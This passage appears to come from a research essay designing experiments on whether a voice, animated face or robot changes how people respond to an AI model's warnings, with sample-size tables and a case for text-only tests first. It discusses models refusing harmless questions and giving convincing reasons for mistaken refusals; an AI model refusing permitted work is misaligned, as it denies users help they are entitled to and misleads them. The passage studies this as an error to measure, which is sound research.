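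The loudspeaker, face and robot would play the same recording from the same spot. A chime would come before every message, including the written one, so people would not miss the text because it was silent. The written message would stay on the screen so people could reread it. If a participant asked why, the assistant would repeat its reason once in the same words.

A live language model would make the task more realistic but change what the experiment measures. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, describe Deskmate, software that adds an animated figure to a commercial voice assistant without changing the voice or how the service generates answers. Researchers can show no figure, a still one or one whose mouth moves with the sound. But people may speak differently to a figure, and the assistant will then answer differently, so the experiment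 would measure the combined effect of the figure and the changed conversation. Hamada and Gu recommend recorded audio for isolating the figure's own effect, but they have not yet tested whether there is such an effect.

The recordings would show whether a face changes how people respond to the same warning. The live version, which Deskmate can run online, would show what happens when someone adds a face to a real product.

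### How many people the experiment would need

Suppose 50% of people accept a valid warning in text, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% with a voice. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

Rounding up slightly gives 390 per group, or 780 people for one comparison between two forms.

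That comparison would show only whether a voice raises acceptance of valid warnings. To find out whether it helps people tell valid warnings from mistaken ones, researchers need to compare two differences:

(*a* for voice − *a* for text) − (*b* for voice − *b* for text).

This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the voice depends on whether the warning is valid. The estimate combines the random error of four groups instead of two, which roughly doubles its variance. Detecting a 10-point interaction therefore takes about 780 people in each of the four groups.

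The interaction may also be smaller than the effect on valid warnings. If a voice raised acceptance of valid warnings by 10 points and acceptance of mistaken ones by 5, the interaction would be 5 points, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample.

| Question | Groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a voice raise acceptance of valid warnings by 10 points? | 2 | 390 | 780 |
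| Does a voice, a face or a robot do so, allowing for three comparisons with text? | 4 | 510 | 2,040 |
| Does a voice raise acceptance of valid warnings by 10 points more than mistaken ones? | 4 | 780 | 3,120 |
| Does it do so by 5 points more? | 4 | 3,100 | 12,400 |

These totals assume one message per person. If each participant received one valid and one mistaken warning, the third question would need at most 1,560 people, and fewer if those who accepted one warning also tended to accept the other. But the first warning could affect responses to the second, as an early false alarm did in the driving experiment. Half the participants should therefore receive the mistaken warning first, and the researchers should also analyse the first warnings separately.

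The robot would slow the study most, because testing 390 people on one robot at 20 minutes each would take 130 hours. Researchers could save time by first comparing text, voice and face online, then comparing the robot against a loudspeaker in the same laboratory. They should not compare the laboratory robot with an online text group, because the room and the researchers might affect people as much as the robot does.

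A finer measure of behaviour could also reduce the number of participants needed. Faber and colleagues counted how many of 300 optional questions people answered for a robot, which gives more information about each person than a yes-or-no result. In the packing task, researchers could count how many times each participant asked again or measure how long they kept trying. They would still need to record who used the second printer, since a person can do that without arguing.

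### Why text tests should come first

An experiment of this size would be slow and expensive, while a developer can run thousands of written prompts on every new version of a model. Text tests are also easy to repeat with the same prompts, so a change in the refusal rate is more likely to come from the model than from a different speaker, a noisy room or a new group of participants.

Text-only tests also separate what a model says from how it sounds. If a model refuses a harmless question in writing, a better voice will not fix the error. In Wang and colleagues' tests with written cues, Gemini-3-Pro often failed to respond suitably to anger even when the transcript mentioned it, so its developer could start on that problem without recording any angry voices. When a model handles the written cue but not the spoken one, as with a child's voice, the developer knows to work on the audio.

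Testers could sensibly start with the written request, then test the same request spoken, and then test pairs of recordings that differ only in voice or background. Each stage should include cases where the model ought to answer normally. These tests would estimate how often the system's refusals and warnings are right and how often it fails to give one when it should.

Developers would not need to repeat the experiment with people for every new model, because it uses fixed recordings. They could combine its estimates of *a* and *b* with the new model's *q*, as long as the new model's mistakes were about as convincing as those in the recordings. If a model gave more plausible reasons for its mistaken refusals, they would need a new experiment, even if the model made fewer such refusals.
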